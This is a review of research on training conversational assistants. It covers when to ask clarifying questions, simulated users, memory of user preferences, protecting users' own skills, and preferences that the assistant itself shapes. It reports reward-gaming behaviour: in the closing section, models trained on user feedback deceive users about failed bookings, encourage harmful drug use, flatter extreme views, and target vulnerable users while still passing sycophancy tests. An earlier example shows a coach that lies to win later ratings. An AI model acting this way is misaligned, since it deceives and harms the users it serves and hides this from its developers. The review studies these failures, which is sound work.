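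Suppose getting the wood right is worth 8 points and getting the food right is worth 2. Without asking, the assistant would guess the wood correctly 40% of the time and the food 50% of the time. An answer about the wood then adds 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 points on average, and an answer about the food adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. If each question takes the user effort equivalent to 1.5 points, the assistant should ask about the wood and guess the food. If the conversation had already made it 90% sure of the wood, an answer would add only 0.8 points, so it should guess both.

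Some questions help only later in a conversation. The answer to "What is the picture for?" may not settle any detail of the picture, but it helps the assistant choose which details to ask about next. An assistant that values each question separately will undervalue this one, which is a reason to train on whole conversations.

M R and colleagues created training tasks from detailed image descriptions. A language model split each description into details, weighted them by importance, hid some, and turned the rest into a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked, and some simulated users ran out of patience. The assistant then wrote its own description, and a judge checked which hidden details it included. For example, if the hidden details are a red car (weight 0.9), a cat on the left (0.6) and a cloudy sky (0.3), an assistant that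 includes the car and the cat scores 1.5 / 1.8, or 83%. With equal weights, it would score 67%.

The researchers then had 76 people use the assistants in 456 sessions to try to reproduce reference images. With the trained assistant, a modified version of the open model Qwen3-8B, people got significantly closer to the reference while answering significantly fewer questions and spending less time. CollabLLM and other earlier work suggested that training on outcomes leads assistants to ask more questions, but this study suggests that it can also lead them to ask fewer and better ones.

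It is less clear that the model learned to tell important details from trivial ones. Scoring with the importance weights and scoring all details equally gave the same ranking in every evaluation. The more important details were also more likely to be hidden, so an assistant could do well by asking about whatever was missing. A reference image also supplies a definite answer to nearly every question, whereas someone with a vague idea for a birthday card might not know what colour she wants until she sees one in blue.

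### Working out which task the user means

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) separate understanding a task from carrying it out. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a series of decisions in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. Here, the full situation is the task the user has in mind, how much of it she has expressed or refined, and the conversation. The assistant sees only the conversation and must decide at each turn whether to keep talking or start work.

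In one shopping task from Dai and colleagues, the user wants a toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the researchers asked the model in a separate conversation to rank 15 possible tasks. Guessing would pick the right one about 7% of the time. With the vaguest opening requests, 14 models averaged 22% on shopping, 28% on professional work and 32% on programming tasks. People in the same setting reached 48%. The researchers report that this was better than any model, but that presumably isn't true for each kind of task separately, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61% on programming. They ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the models' scores.

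Longer conversations weren't enough for a model to pick the right product reliably. GPT-5.4 usually started work after one or two turns and picked the right product 13% of the time. The smallest Qwen model continued for six to eight turns on average and picked it 16% of the time. The Qwen model gathered more information but used it poorly.

The researchers also trained the smallest Qwen model, which improved but still did worse than people. The training reward was a version of one of their evaluation scores with different settings. The evaluation score was:

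score = 1.5 × position of the right task − 0.02 × number of turns

The position is 1 if the model ranks the right task first and 0 if it ranks it last. With 15 candidates, moving up one place is worth about 0.11, or slightly more than five turns. But moving from second to first is worth no more than moving from fifteenth to fourteenth, although only the move to first changes what the user gets. On professional work, GPT-5.4 scored higher than the largest Qwen model (0.85 against 0.74), even though it chose the right task less often (22% of the time against 39%). A developer who wants the model to choose the right task would need to give first place a much larger reward.

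### Predicting the reply before sending a draft

An assistant can sometimes predict how a user would correct its work. If a user has asked for a friendly email and the draft sounds cold, the assistant can fix the tone without asking. Zeng and colleagues train a model to do this by having it predict the user's reply to each draft. At each turn, the model can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. If the predicted reply to a draft is a complaint, the model revises the draft before the user sees it.

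During training, the simulated user reveals how it would have replied to each draft, including the discarded ones. The model learns to make these replies more probable in its predictions, much as a language model learns to predict ordinary text. It also learns by reinforcement from the reward for the whole conversation:

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

Effort runs from 0 to 1 and combines the number of user turns with the length of the user's and the assistant's messages. The penalty for effort never exceeds 0.01, but it still affects training. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several conversations about the same task and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose four conversations succeed, with efforts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards differ by less than 0.01, but after the division, the best scores about +1.3 and the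 worst about −1.3. If one of the four fails, that failure accounts for most of the spread, and the differences in effort matter much less. The model therefore learns to get the task right first, and then to save the user effort.

In tests with simulated users, the method reached 79.6% accuracy on a collaborative mathematics task, compared with 74.1% for ordinary GRPO. Training the model to predict user replies also reduced their number by 8% on coding and 17% on writing, compared with using the same reward without that training. When Zeng and colleagues instead encouraged the model to ask more questions, its task score fell in all three domains.

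The method can't supply facts that only the user has. If she hasn't said who the email is for, the model can only guess at her reply, and revising based on that guess may only polish a wrong draft. The model should ask her instead, so it also has to learn when to ask and when to draft. The measure of effort also ignores the time a real user would spend waiting for the model to write the hidden drafts.

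### Whether simulated users are good practice partners

All these language models practised with simulated users, so what they learned depends partly on how those users behave. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators by how much people liked the assistants trained with them. The researchers trained the same small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, against different simulators and kept everything else constant. Two language models scored each finished conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward.

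Suh and colleagues tested three versions of the usual simulator, a language model instructed to role-play a user. They also built a learned simulator by training the same 14-billion-parameter model on real users' messages from WildChat. The first test used WildBench, where a judge checks a reply against about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the original assistant | Requirements met |
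|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play throughout | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real user's first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with varied personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Learned from real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

WildBench tests only one reply per conversation and draws on the same population of users as the learned simulator, so the study with 283 people is more convincing. Participants talked to pairs of assistants and chose the one they preferred. The assistant trained with role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, which is indistinguishable from chance. The one trained with the learned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the role-play version. These gains are modest, but role-play training apparently produced no improvement that people could notice, even though the assistant earned higher rewards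 with the role-play simulator.

Suh and colleagues attribute this to how predictable the role-players are. A language model trained to be a helpful assistant tends to be cooperative and well organised when it plays a user, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An assistant trained only with cooperative, well-organised users has much the same problem as the self-play cook whose partner always walked clockwise.

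Using a larger role-player didn't help much. The win rate against the original assistant was 60.0% when a newer model with 14 billion parameters played the user and 63.3% when one with 32 billion did. The assistants trained with these two models and with the original role-player performed about equally when compared directly. Enlarging the learned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters did help, raising the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. A better language model doesn't automatically imitate users better, but when trained on real messages, it can learn more about how users behave.

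The advantage also depended on the task. Compared with the simplest role-play version, the learned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on interacting with the user.

These results seem to conflict with other evidence. CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and the resulting assistant increased satisfaction among 201 real people. M R and colleagues also used language models with instructions as simulated users. Differences in the rewards may explain the conflict. In both of those studies, the reward depended at least partly on comparing the result with a hidden solution or description, so the simulated user mainly supplied facts. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, judges scored open-ended conversations,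 and the assistant could score well by handling the simulated user's particular habits. A crude simulator may therefore be good enough to teach an assistant to find missing facts, but a poor way to teach it to handle the rest of a conversation.

Researchers can easily spot the problem before testing with people by pairing an assistant with simulated users that weren't used in its training. When Suh and colleagues did this, assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the learned simulator, but the assistant trained with the learned simulator did well with role-players.

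### Building simulated users from real histories

A learned simulator requires training a model on users' messages. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoInteract, a method that keeps the simulator's weights fixed and learns its instructions instead. The researchers, mostly at Meta, started with records of people working with coding agents.

First, they improved a general description of how users behave. The simulator, a language model, received the start of a real conversation and wrote the user's next message. The same model then compared this message with the user's real one and proposed changes to the description. Next, they wrote a profile for each real user, covering traits such as how vague she is and how often she pushes back or changes her requirements. To get more simulated users, they varied the profiles' surface details but used only combinations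 of traits found in real users.

The simulated users then discuss programming tasks that already have automatic tests. AutoInteract keeps a conversation only if it seems realistic and has the right difficulty, meaning that the model to be trained scores at most 40% on it and a stronger model scores at least 70%. In one case, the simulated user gave away the likely fix, and the weaker model scored 67%. The system made the user reveal less, but then even the stronger model had too little information. A third version, which restored an example file and the expected behaviour, had the right difficulty.

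During training, the model receives a prewritten conversation and writes only the last reply, which the tests then score. It therefore practises combining requirements that arrive over several messages, but not asking for them. On a multi-turn version of a programming benchmark, the smaller of two models improved from 23.0% to 43.2%, compared with 36.7% after training on the same tasks without conversations. The larger model improved from 37.2% to 50.6%, compared with 38.0%.

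The realistic users seem to have contributed less than other parts of the method. When Li and colleagues replaced them with a single fixed description of a user, the smaller model's average over three benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 32.0. It fell to 28.2 without multi-turn conversations and to 25.0 when a language model, rather than the tests, judged the answers. Realistic users helped most clearly on a set of 109 larger tasks, of which the model could reliably solve about 18, compared with 14. This fits Suh and colleagues' finding that the simulator matters less for coding.

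On the larger tasks, a measure of how often the user had to correct the assistant rose after training, from 3.78 to 6.58 for the smaller model and from 2.91 to 3.44 for the larger one. The trained models solved more tasks, which may have given users more reason to keep going. But an assistant that finishes more work by relying on more corrections from its partner hasn't clearly become better at coordination. The users in these tests were also simulated, so the experiment can't show whether real programmers would find the exchange worthwhile.

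### When asking becomes a habit

Training with simulated users can also change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this effect in Beam, an open-weight model for coding and other work with tools. Part of its training used simulated users who needed help with tasks such as customer service. They didn't always give all the information at the start, and some tasks required the model to ask for the rest. Afterwards, it also asked unnecessary questions in other conversations.

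Cursor's Composer asked too many questions because of a flaw in its reward. Beam learned to ask questions on training tasks where they were appropriate, then carried the habit into conversations where they weren't. When training includes few complete requests, a model gets little practice at recognising them. M R and colleagues' method may carry the same risk, since every request in their training data was missing at least one detail.

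Reflection AI added two graders to the part of training that rewards helpful conversation. One penalised unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions, and the other penalised withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. Each penalty multiplies the original reward. Suppose an answer earns 0.7 for helpfulness, and adding three needless questions at the end raises that to 0.8. If the first grader multiplies the longer version's reward by 0.75, it falls to 0.6, below the shorter version's 0.7. The company set the strength of each penalty by how often human labels confirmed the problems that grader flagged. It reports that follow-up questions and requests for clarification both became less common, but doesn't say by how much.

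The remedy risks penalising useful questions. In this part of training, graders judged a single reply to the user's first message, so they couldn't see whether a question would have led to a better result. In the tenant's case, assistant B's question about what she hoped to get from her landlord might well count as clarifying instead of answering. Developers could continue a sample of the penalised conversations with simulated users, and remove the penalty where the user's answer led to a better result.

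### What a partner's own actions reveal

People who share a task can learn what their partner wants by watching as well as by asking questions. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot passes ingredients to a person assembling pizzas in a kitchen. The person can press a button to approve or disapprove of what the robot has just done, but she is busy and may rarely press it, so the robot also learns from how she makes the pizzas.

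Candon and colleagues build on the assistance game but split the shared reward into two parts. The robot knows the first part, which is for making the pizzas. The second part is for respecting the person's preferences about how to work together, and the robot has to learn these. It assumes that she chooses her own actions with a probability that depends on their reward:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × reward of the action)

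The number β measures how consistently she chooses the better action. With two possible actions, her choice probabilities again follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to her actions instead of her stated preferences.

For example, suppose a person is making two pizzas and may prefer either to finish one at a time or to add each ingredient to both before moving on. The robot initially assigns each preference a probability of 50%. After putting tomato on the first pizza, she adds cheese to it too. If following her preference is worth 2 points more than going against it and β is 1, she would do this 88% of the time if she prefers to finish one pizza first and 12% of the time otherwise. The robot therefore raises its probability that she prefers to finish one pizza first to 88%. After a second choice of the same kind, the probability reaches 98%, and the robot can bring the next topping for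 that pizza without any explicit feedback. If β were only 0.1, the first choice would raise the probability to just 55%. A robot that overestimates β will therefore change its estimate too much in response to a careless movement.

The same calculation also uses button presses. It treats approval as evidence that the robot's action was better than the alternatives, and disapproval as evidence that one of the alternatives would have been better. In simulations, combining the two kinds of feedback gave better estimates of people's preferences than either kind alone. Candon and colleagues report a similar trend with real participants, though this is weaker support than the simulation results.

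The method assumes that the same preferences apply to the person's actions and the robot's. This is reasonable for the order of toppings, but often wrong when partners divide the work. A cook who has been chopping vegetables may want the robot to wash the dishes. The same problem arises with writing assistants. A user who writes the opening of a report in short, plain sentences probably wants the rest to match, but if she types her requests that way, she may just be in a hurry and could still want a detailed answer.

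The robot also needs information about what else the person could have done, because each choice counts as a rejection of the alternatives. In the kitchen, the robot can list those alternatives, but an AI assistant can't list all the ways a user could have rewritten a paragraph they left unchanged.

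## Adaptation over time and what users can do unaided

A robot that learns how someone likes to make pizza adapts to her, but she may also change because of the robot. Over months of use, both changes happen together, and records of their joint work don't distinguish one from the other.

The Spanish learner whose emails an assistant corrects every week might spend 20 minutes on an email with its help in January and 8 minutes in June. The assistant may have learned how formal she likes to be, she may have learned more Spanish, or she may have started pasting in English for the assistant to translate. Two tests in June would help distinguish these explanations. In the first, she writes an email with the assistant's memory of her switched off. If that takes 11 minutes, the memory accounts for 3 of the 12 minutes saved. In the second, she writes an email without the assistant. If that takes as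 long as an unaided email did in January and the result is no better, the other 9 minutes probably came from handing over more of the work.

### How a system builds up a picture of its user

Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, describe VARS, a system that adapts to each user without retraining the language model. Like CIPHER, which learned from edits, it stores written descriptions of preferences. It also learns from the user's next messages which descriptions to use:

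1. A small model reads the latest messages and writes any preferences as rules, such as "when solving algebra, show each step".
2. VARS stores each rule on a card, along with a vector, a list of 256 numbers that is similar for similar cards.
3. When a request arrives, VARS finds up to 64 candidate cards, scores them, and adds the top three to the prompt.
4. It turns the user's next message into a reward between −1 and 1 by looking for keywords. "Incorrect" and "redo" lower the reward, while "thanks" and "continue" raise it.
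5. It uses the reward to update a vector that represents the user.

The score of a card is:

score = relevance to the request + (user vector · card vector)

The last term is the dot product, which is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. The update moves the user vector towards the cards that VARS has just used if the reward was above the user's running average, and away from them if it was below:

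change = η × g × (reward − average reward) × (mean vector of the cards used − mean vector expected from the scores)

Here η is the learning rate, and g is an estimate of how much the choice of cards contributed to the user's reaction. After a clear complaint, g is 0.9 if none of the retrieved cards resembled the request. If at least one did, g is 0.2, because the language model is then more likely to have caused the complaint.

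The user vector has two parts. The short-term part learns quickly, loses 10% of its value every turn and restarts at zero each session. The long-term part learns a fifth as fast, carries over between sessions and never fades.

This rule can turn a passing need into a lasting preference. Suppose a user is revising for an exam in May and thanks the assistant whenever it shows every step. In June she is back at work and wants only the answer. The short-term part has restarted, but all the changes from May remain in the long-term part, so the card about showing steps still gets a bonus. Her complaints will reduce the bonus, but perhaps slowly. When a card resembles the request, g is 0.6 for thanks and 0.2 for complaints, so with an average reward of zero it takes three complaints to cancel one thank-you. (A complaint counts for more after a long run of thanks, because the average is then higher.)

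The cards can also cause the same error. VARS adds some rules to every prompt, including any whose condition has fewer than three words and no technical terms. If a user on a train asks for one-line answers and the small model writes the condition as "when travelling", she could also get one-line answers at her desk.

Hao and colleagues didn't test for these errors, since their simulated users' preferences never changed. A simple remedy would be to let the long-term part fade too. If it lost 1% per session, half of an old preference would be gone after 69 sessions. But the record of a blind user's need for image descriptions would fade just as fast if the need seldom came up. It may be better to ask users now and then whether an old preference still holds.

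The experiment covered 60 simulated users, each with 60 sessions of mathematics or programming and an average of 43 preferences about style:

| Method | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | Tokens the user wrote per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| Written summary after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| Cards without a user vector | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |
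| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |

VARS saved users some typing but didn't solve significantly more tasks than written summaries did. Retrieving cards without a user vector was worse than having no memory, apparently because the model tried to satisfy too many preferences at once. The long-term part of the user vector may not have helped much, since its average length after 60 sessions was only 0.0033. If the card vectors have a length of about 1, it would change a score by less than 0.01, which would rarely alter the top three cards.

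### What people can do when the help is gone

A system that is well adapted to its user can still leave her less able to work alone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints rather than direct answers. A control group had no AI.

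During practice, students using GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the control group's, and those using GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. When students no longer had access to the AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than the control group's. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but the 127% improvement in practice didn't produce a comparable improvement afterwards.

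Other experiments have found lasting benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, the difference was 3.9 points.

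Students in the mathematics experiment were learning by solving problems, so an answer from the AI replaced the exercise. Those in the other experiment were reading about gene editing and needed explanations, which is mostly what they asked for. About 61% of the AI users had it help them understand, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work submitted better essays than the control group, but no longer did better when they wrote without AI a week later. This comparison is weak, because students chose how to use the AI and 9% is probably only about seven people.

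Contractor and Reyes also cite mixed results from professional work. In one experiment, developers who used AI to learn a new programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. In another, a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

An assistant can also comment on a person's work without doing it. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a simulated person with problems such as a lost job. Between conversations, some received feedback on their messages from an AI coach. Of these, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of people who got no feedback. The improvement came within a single session, so it may not last.

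Two studies from October 2026 look more closely at what the assistant and the user write. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 139 people played Connect Four and 111 played Othello, first with an assistant and then alone. The assistant always had the best next move and could coach the player or reveal the move on request.

In both games, people who explained their own thinking to the assistant more often did better alone. In the Othello study, people also did better alone when more of the assistant's replies explained the position on the board (a correlation of +0.23), and worse when more of them gave the next move (−0.24). People who asked for the solution tended to score better with the assistant and worse afterwards without it. The two scores were negatively correlated (−0.31).

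These are correlations, and neither study varied how people or the assistant behaved. A player who likes working things out may ask about the position, receive an explanation and do well later, even if the explanation taught her nothing. Li and colleagues adjusted for skill before the assistant was available, but their measures of skill barely predicted unaided scores. The two findings about the assistant's replies were also exploratory, and each correlation explains only about 5 or 6% of the variation in people's ranks. On average, Othello players who had used the assistant did no better or worse alone than 100 people who had never had it.

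Bastani and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because they decided which students got hints. But it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in other ways. The natural next step would be to randomly assign players to an assistant that either explains the position or gives the move.

How much unaided ability is worth preserving depends on the task and on what the person wants. People can reasonably do without it when an assistant is always available and does the task reliably, just as few people mind being unable to calculate square roots by hand. But someone has to notice when the assistant fails, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that long use of automation erodes the skills this requires. Some people also want the ability for its own sake,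 as the Spanish learner presumably does, though someone translating a parking ticket may not.

### Rewarding a student's later success

Developers can include later ability in the reward, as Buçinca and colleagues did when training a policy to choose between kinds of decision support. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a mathematics tutor on conversations with a simulated student. After each conversation, the student model tries the problem several times. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate, and the reward is:

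reward = solve rate after the conversation − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the teaching, otherwise 0)

Language models act as judges, checking whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its guidance was helpful. Suppose a tutor that states the answer gets a solve rate of 0.9, and one that gives hints gets 0.5. With λ = 0, stating the answer earns more. With λ = 0.75, it earns 0.15 and the hints earn 0.5. The results followed roughly this pattern:

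| Tutor | Rise in solve rate after the conversation | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With λ = 0, the tutor learned to raise the solve rate but taught badly. The penalty fixes much of this, but the solve rate is still a poor measure of learning. The student answers the same problem with the conversation in view, so it can succeed by following the hints without understanding anything new. Testing it on a different problem a week later wouldn't measure learning either, because the student model's weights are fixed and without the conversation it would be exactly as able as before. A simulated student of this kind can show whether a hint is usable, but not whether a person will remember it.

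Other tutoring rewards also cover no more than the student's next step. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trains a tutor on predictions of whether the student's next answer will be correct, combined with a rating of the tutor's teaching. *StudentSim* (2026) rewards a chess tutor when a simulated student replaces a bad move with a better one. The simulated student was trained on real students' records, and training with it produced a better tutor than using GPT-5.4 as the student. But the reward still depends on a move made right after the tutor's advice, in the same position.

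The best evidence from real students comes from a system that chooses exercises. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues analysed data from 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei who took a five-month programming course. All had the same chatbot, which normally withheld answers until a student had made an effort. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise for half the students, selected at random, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

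The algorithm estimates how well a student started, how much she could achieve with enough practice and how fast she learns. It updates these estimates from her serious attempts at each exercise and the quality of her conversations with the chatbot. It then simulates many sequences of exercises, finds the one with the best predicted performance and gives her the first exercise in it. It repeats this process after she finishes each exercise.

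Students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. If scores followed a bell curve, this would move an average student from the 50th to the 56th percentile. The gain was modest, but it lasted until a real exam and required no extra teaching time. According to The Hechinger Report, the gain was larger for students new to the programming language, and the participants were volunteers, many of them highly motivated. The trial also provides no evidence on how to train the chatbot's own replies, because these were the same for both groups.

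### Rewarding what a person can still bring about

Tutoring rewards require a problem with a known answer. Empowerment requires no particular goal, because it measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment = uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty about it once the person's action is known

More precisely, her empowerment is the largest value this difference can take, given the ways she could choose her actions. If a lift's buttons let her reach any of eight floors, her empowerment is 3 bits, the information needed to pick one of eight. If an assistant always sends the lift to the fifth floor, her empowerment is zero, even if she wanted the fifth floor.

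Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They don't calculate empowerment directly. Their method, Empower, takes programs that people have written and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next piece is. It then picks the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

longest n for which −log P(next n tokens, given the program so far) < η

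The assistant learns to write that much and stop. If η is 0.7, the whole continuation must have a probability of at least about 50%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the first three together have a probability of 77%, but all four have only 23%. The assistant writes three tokens and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The idea is that predictable code involves no real choice, so writing it gets her to her next decision sooner.

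The 18 participants in a study preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. Training needed only existing programs, with no ratings or tests.

But predictable code can be important. The hotel's booking site had a function that counted nights by dividing the hours of a stay by 24. Many programmers would write it the same way, so Empower might well complete it without giving the developer a reason to think about clock changes. Another limitation is that empowerment measures what people can do with the assistant's help. A user who can build anything with the assistant but nothing alone could score very highly, so developers who care about unaided ability would have to measure it separately.

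### Short-term stand-ins for slow outcomes

Chung and colleagues had to wait five months for their exam results. A company that updates its assistant every week can't wait that long, so it needs a surrogate, an early measure that predicts the later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) show how to combine several in *The Surrogate Index*:

1. Find older records that contain both the early measures and the long-term outcome, such as quiz scores, study time and exam results.
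2. Use them to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Give people different versions of the assistant at random, record their early measures and calculate the index for each person.
4. Treat the difference in the average index between versions as the estimated long-term effect.

The method was tested on a job-training programme in California. Researchers could have used employment in the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

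The central assumption is that the early measures capture every way the assistant affects exam results, so that among people with the same early measures, the version they used makes no further difference to their results. The relationship between early measures and exam results must also be the same now as in the older records.

Bastani and colleagues' experiment shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose students without AI average 50 points in both practice and the exam, and in older records each extra point in practice goes with half a point more in the exam. GPT Base raises practice grades by 48%, to 74, so the index predicts an exam score of 62. With a 17% drop from 50, the real score would be about 42. The prediction is too high because students with GPT Base could get high practice grades by asking for the answers, whereas in the older records a high grade meant that a student could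 solve the problems.

A short test without AI would be a better surrogate. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students gained 7.2 points on the immediate test and 3.9 on the later one, so the early result had the right sign but overstated the later gain. Data from earlier students could be used to correct for this fading, but the correction would be wrong for a new assistant if people forgot its lessons faster.

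This problem is worse in training than in a single experiment. Every update creates a new version of the assistant, and the assumption has to hold for each one. Training also reinforces whatever raises the index, including behavior that doesn't help with the exam. Developers could reduce the risk by following a small random group of users for six months and refitting the formula with their results. The weekly updates would still rely on the index, but a growing gap between its predictions and real outcomes would be a reason to change the index.

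### Whose preferences count when people change

Even perfect long-term data wouldn't settle what to reward if the assistant changes what people want. Suppose the Spanish learner would rate a year of lessons at 8 out of 10 in January and a year of instant translations at 2. If she gets the lessons, she still rates them at 8 in December. If she gets the translations, she loses interest in learning and rates them at 9. The lessons are better by her January preferences, but the translations get the higher December rating because the assistant has made her easier to please.

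Always using the January preferences isn't a good solution either. Someone else might begin by wanting only translations, take a few lessons out of curiosity and come to love the language. Few people would call that harmful, but judged by her original preferences, the lessons wasted her time.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function can change at every step, partly because of what the AI does. They compare eight possible goals for the AI, including these:

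| Whose preferences the AI should serve | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Those she had at the start | Worthwhile changes of mind count for nothing |
| Those she has at the end | It can pay to shape her into someone who approves of the result |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Nobody can observe them, and they may not be better |
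| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | The AI has no reason to plan for later benefits, and may still change her by accident |
| All of them, acting only if every version of her would prefer the result to inaction | The AI rarely does anything controversial, even if it would help |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" finds that all eight goals either risk unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious. Ordinary feedback is closest to the first row, since people rate an answer by the preferences they have when they read it. If training counts only that rating, the AI gains little by changing what users will want next month. It gains more if it is rewarded for months of satisfaction, so the longer view needed for learning also creates an incentive to influence people.

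Developers have to choose between these goals, but they can collect information that makes the choice less arbitrary. In January, they could ask the learner what she hopes to be able to do by December and whether she would mind losing interest in Spanish. If her behaviour later departs from her answer, the assistant could show her the answer and ask whether to follow it or her current behaviour. The assistant would still have influenced her by then, but she would at least know what she had wanted before.

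## When training shapes the feedback it learns from

The Spanish learner who came to like instant translations would rate her assistant highly in December, and training on that rating would encourage the next version to keep translating. But the assistant had helped form the preference behind the rating. Any training on users' reactions contains this loop, in which the model's replies change the user and the user's reactions become the model's reward.

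A reply can raise the reward in two ways, and the reward alone is not enough to tell which one occurred. The reply can help the user more, which gives her a better reason to be pleased, or it can alter her judgement, for example by giving her a false belief, a lower expectation or a flattering view of herself.

Suppose a beginner wants to run 5 km by the end of the month and asks an assistant to coach her. She rates its advice out of ten in week one and again in week four. An honest assistant tells her that the goal is ambitious but possible. She gives this a 7, then runs 4 km in week four and, slightly disappointed, gives a 6. A dishonest assistant tells her that hardly any beginner can run 1 km after a month. She finds this discouraging and gives it a 5, but in week four she runs 2 km, is proud of herself and gives a 9.

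If training uses each rating only for the advice that came just before it, the honest answer scores higher in week one, 7 to 5. If training adds up the ratings, the false claim scores higher, 14 to 13. A longer horizon (counting rewards from further in the future) therefore gives a model more ways to earn reward through its effect on the user. But it also makes clarifying questions worthwhile. Assistant B's question to the tenant earned a low rating at first and led to a high one later, as did the false claim about running, so the ratings alone can't distinguish the two.

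### Finding the users who can be misled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback would lead a model to get good ratings by harmful means, such as manipulation or deception. They call this behavior feedback gaming.

They started with Llama-3-8B, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of the test conversations. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers updated the model with KTO, the algorithm that learns from good and bad labels, then collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process. There were four settings:

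| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-like chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Hearing that the booking had worked | Claim that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
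| Questions about politics | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. But every user in these tests rewarded them, which is unrealistic for the therapy chats because many people who are tempted to take drugs would rather hear a warning.

The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received a short background on each user, which included hints that these vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. It learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the backgrounds didn't indicate that the vulnerable users were gullible, so the model could evidently recognise them by other cues.

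A simple calculation shows why a model would learn to single out such a small group. Suppose the 98% of users who are sensible give +1 for a warning and −1 for encouragement, and the vulnerable 2% do the opposite. A model that warns everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, one that encourages everyone averages −0.96, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users averages 1.00. The developers would see satisfaction rise from 0.96 to 1.00 and might reasonably call it better personalisation.

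They could also miss the problem when checking conversations by hand. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a random sample of 100 would contain two vulnerable users on average, and none about 13% of the time. Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) didn't reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

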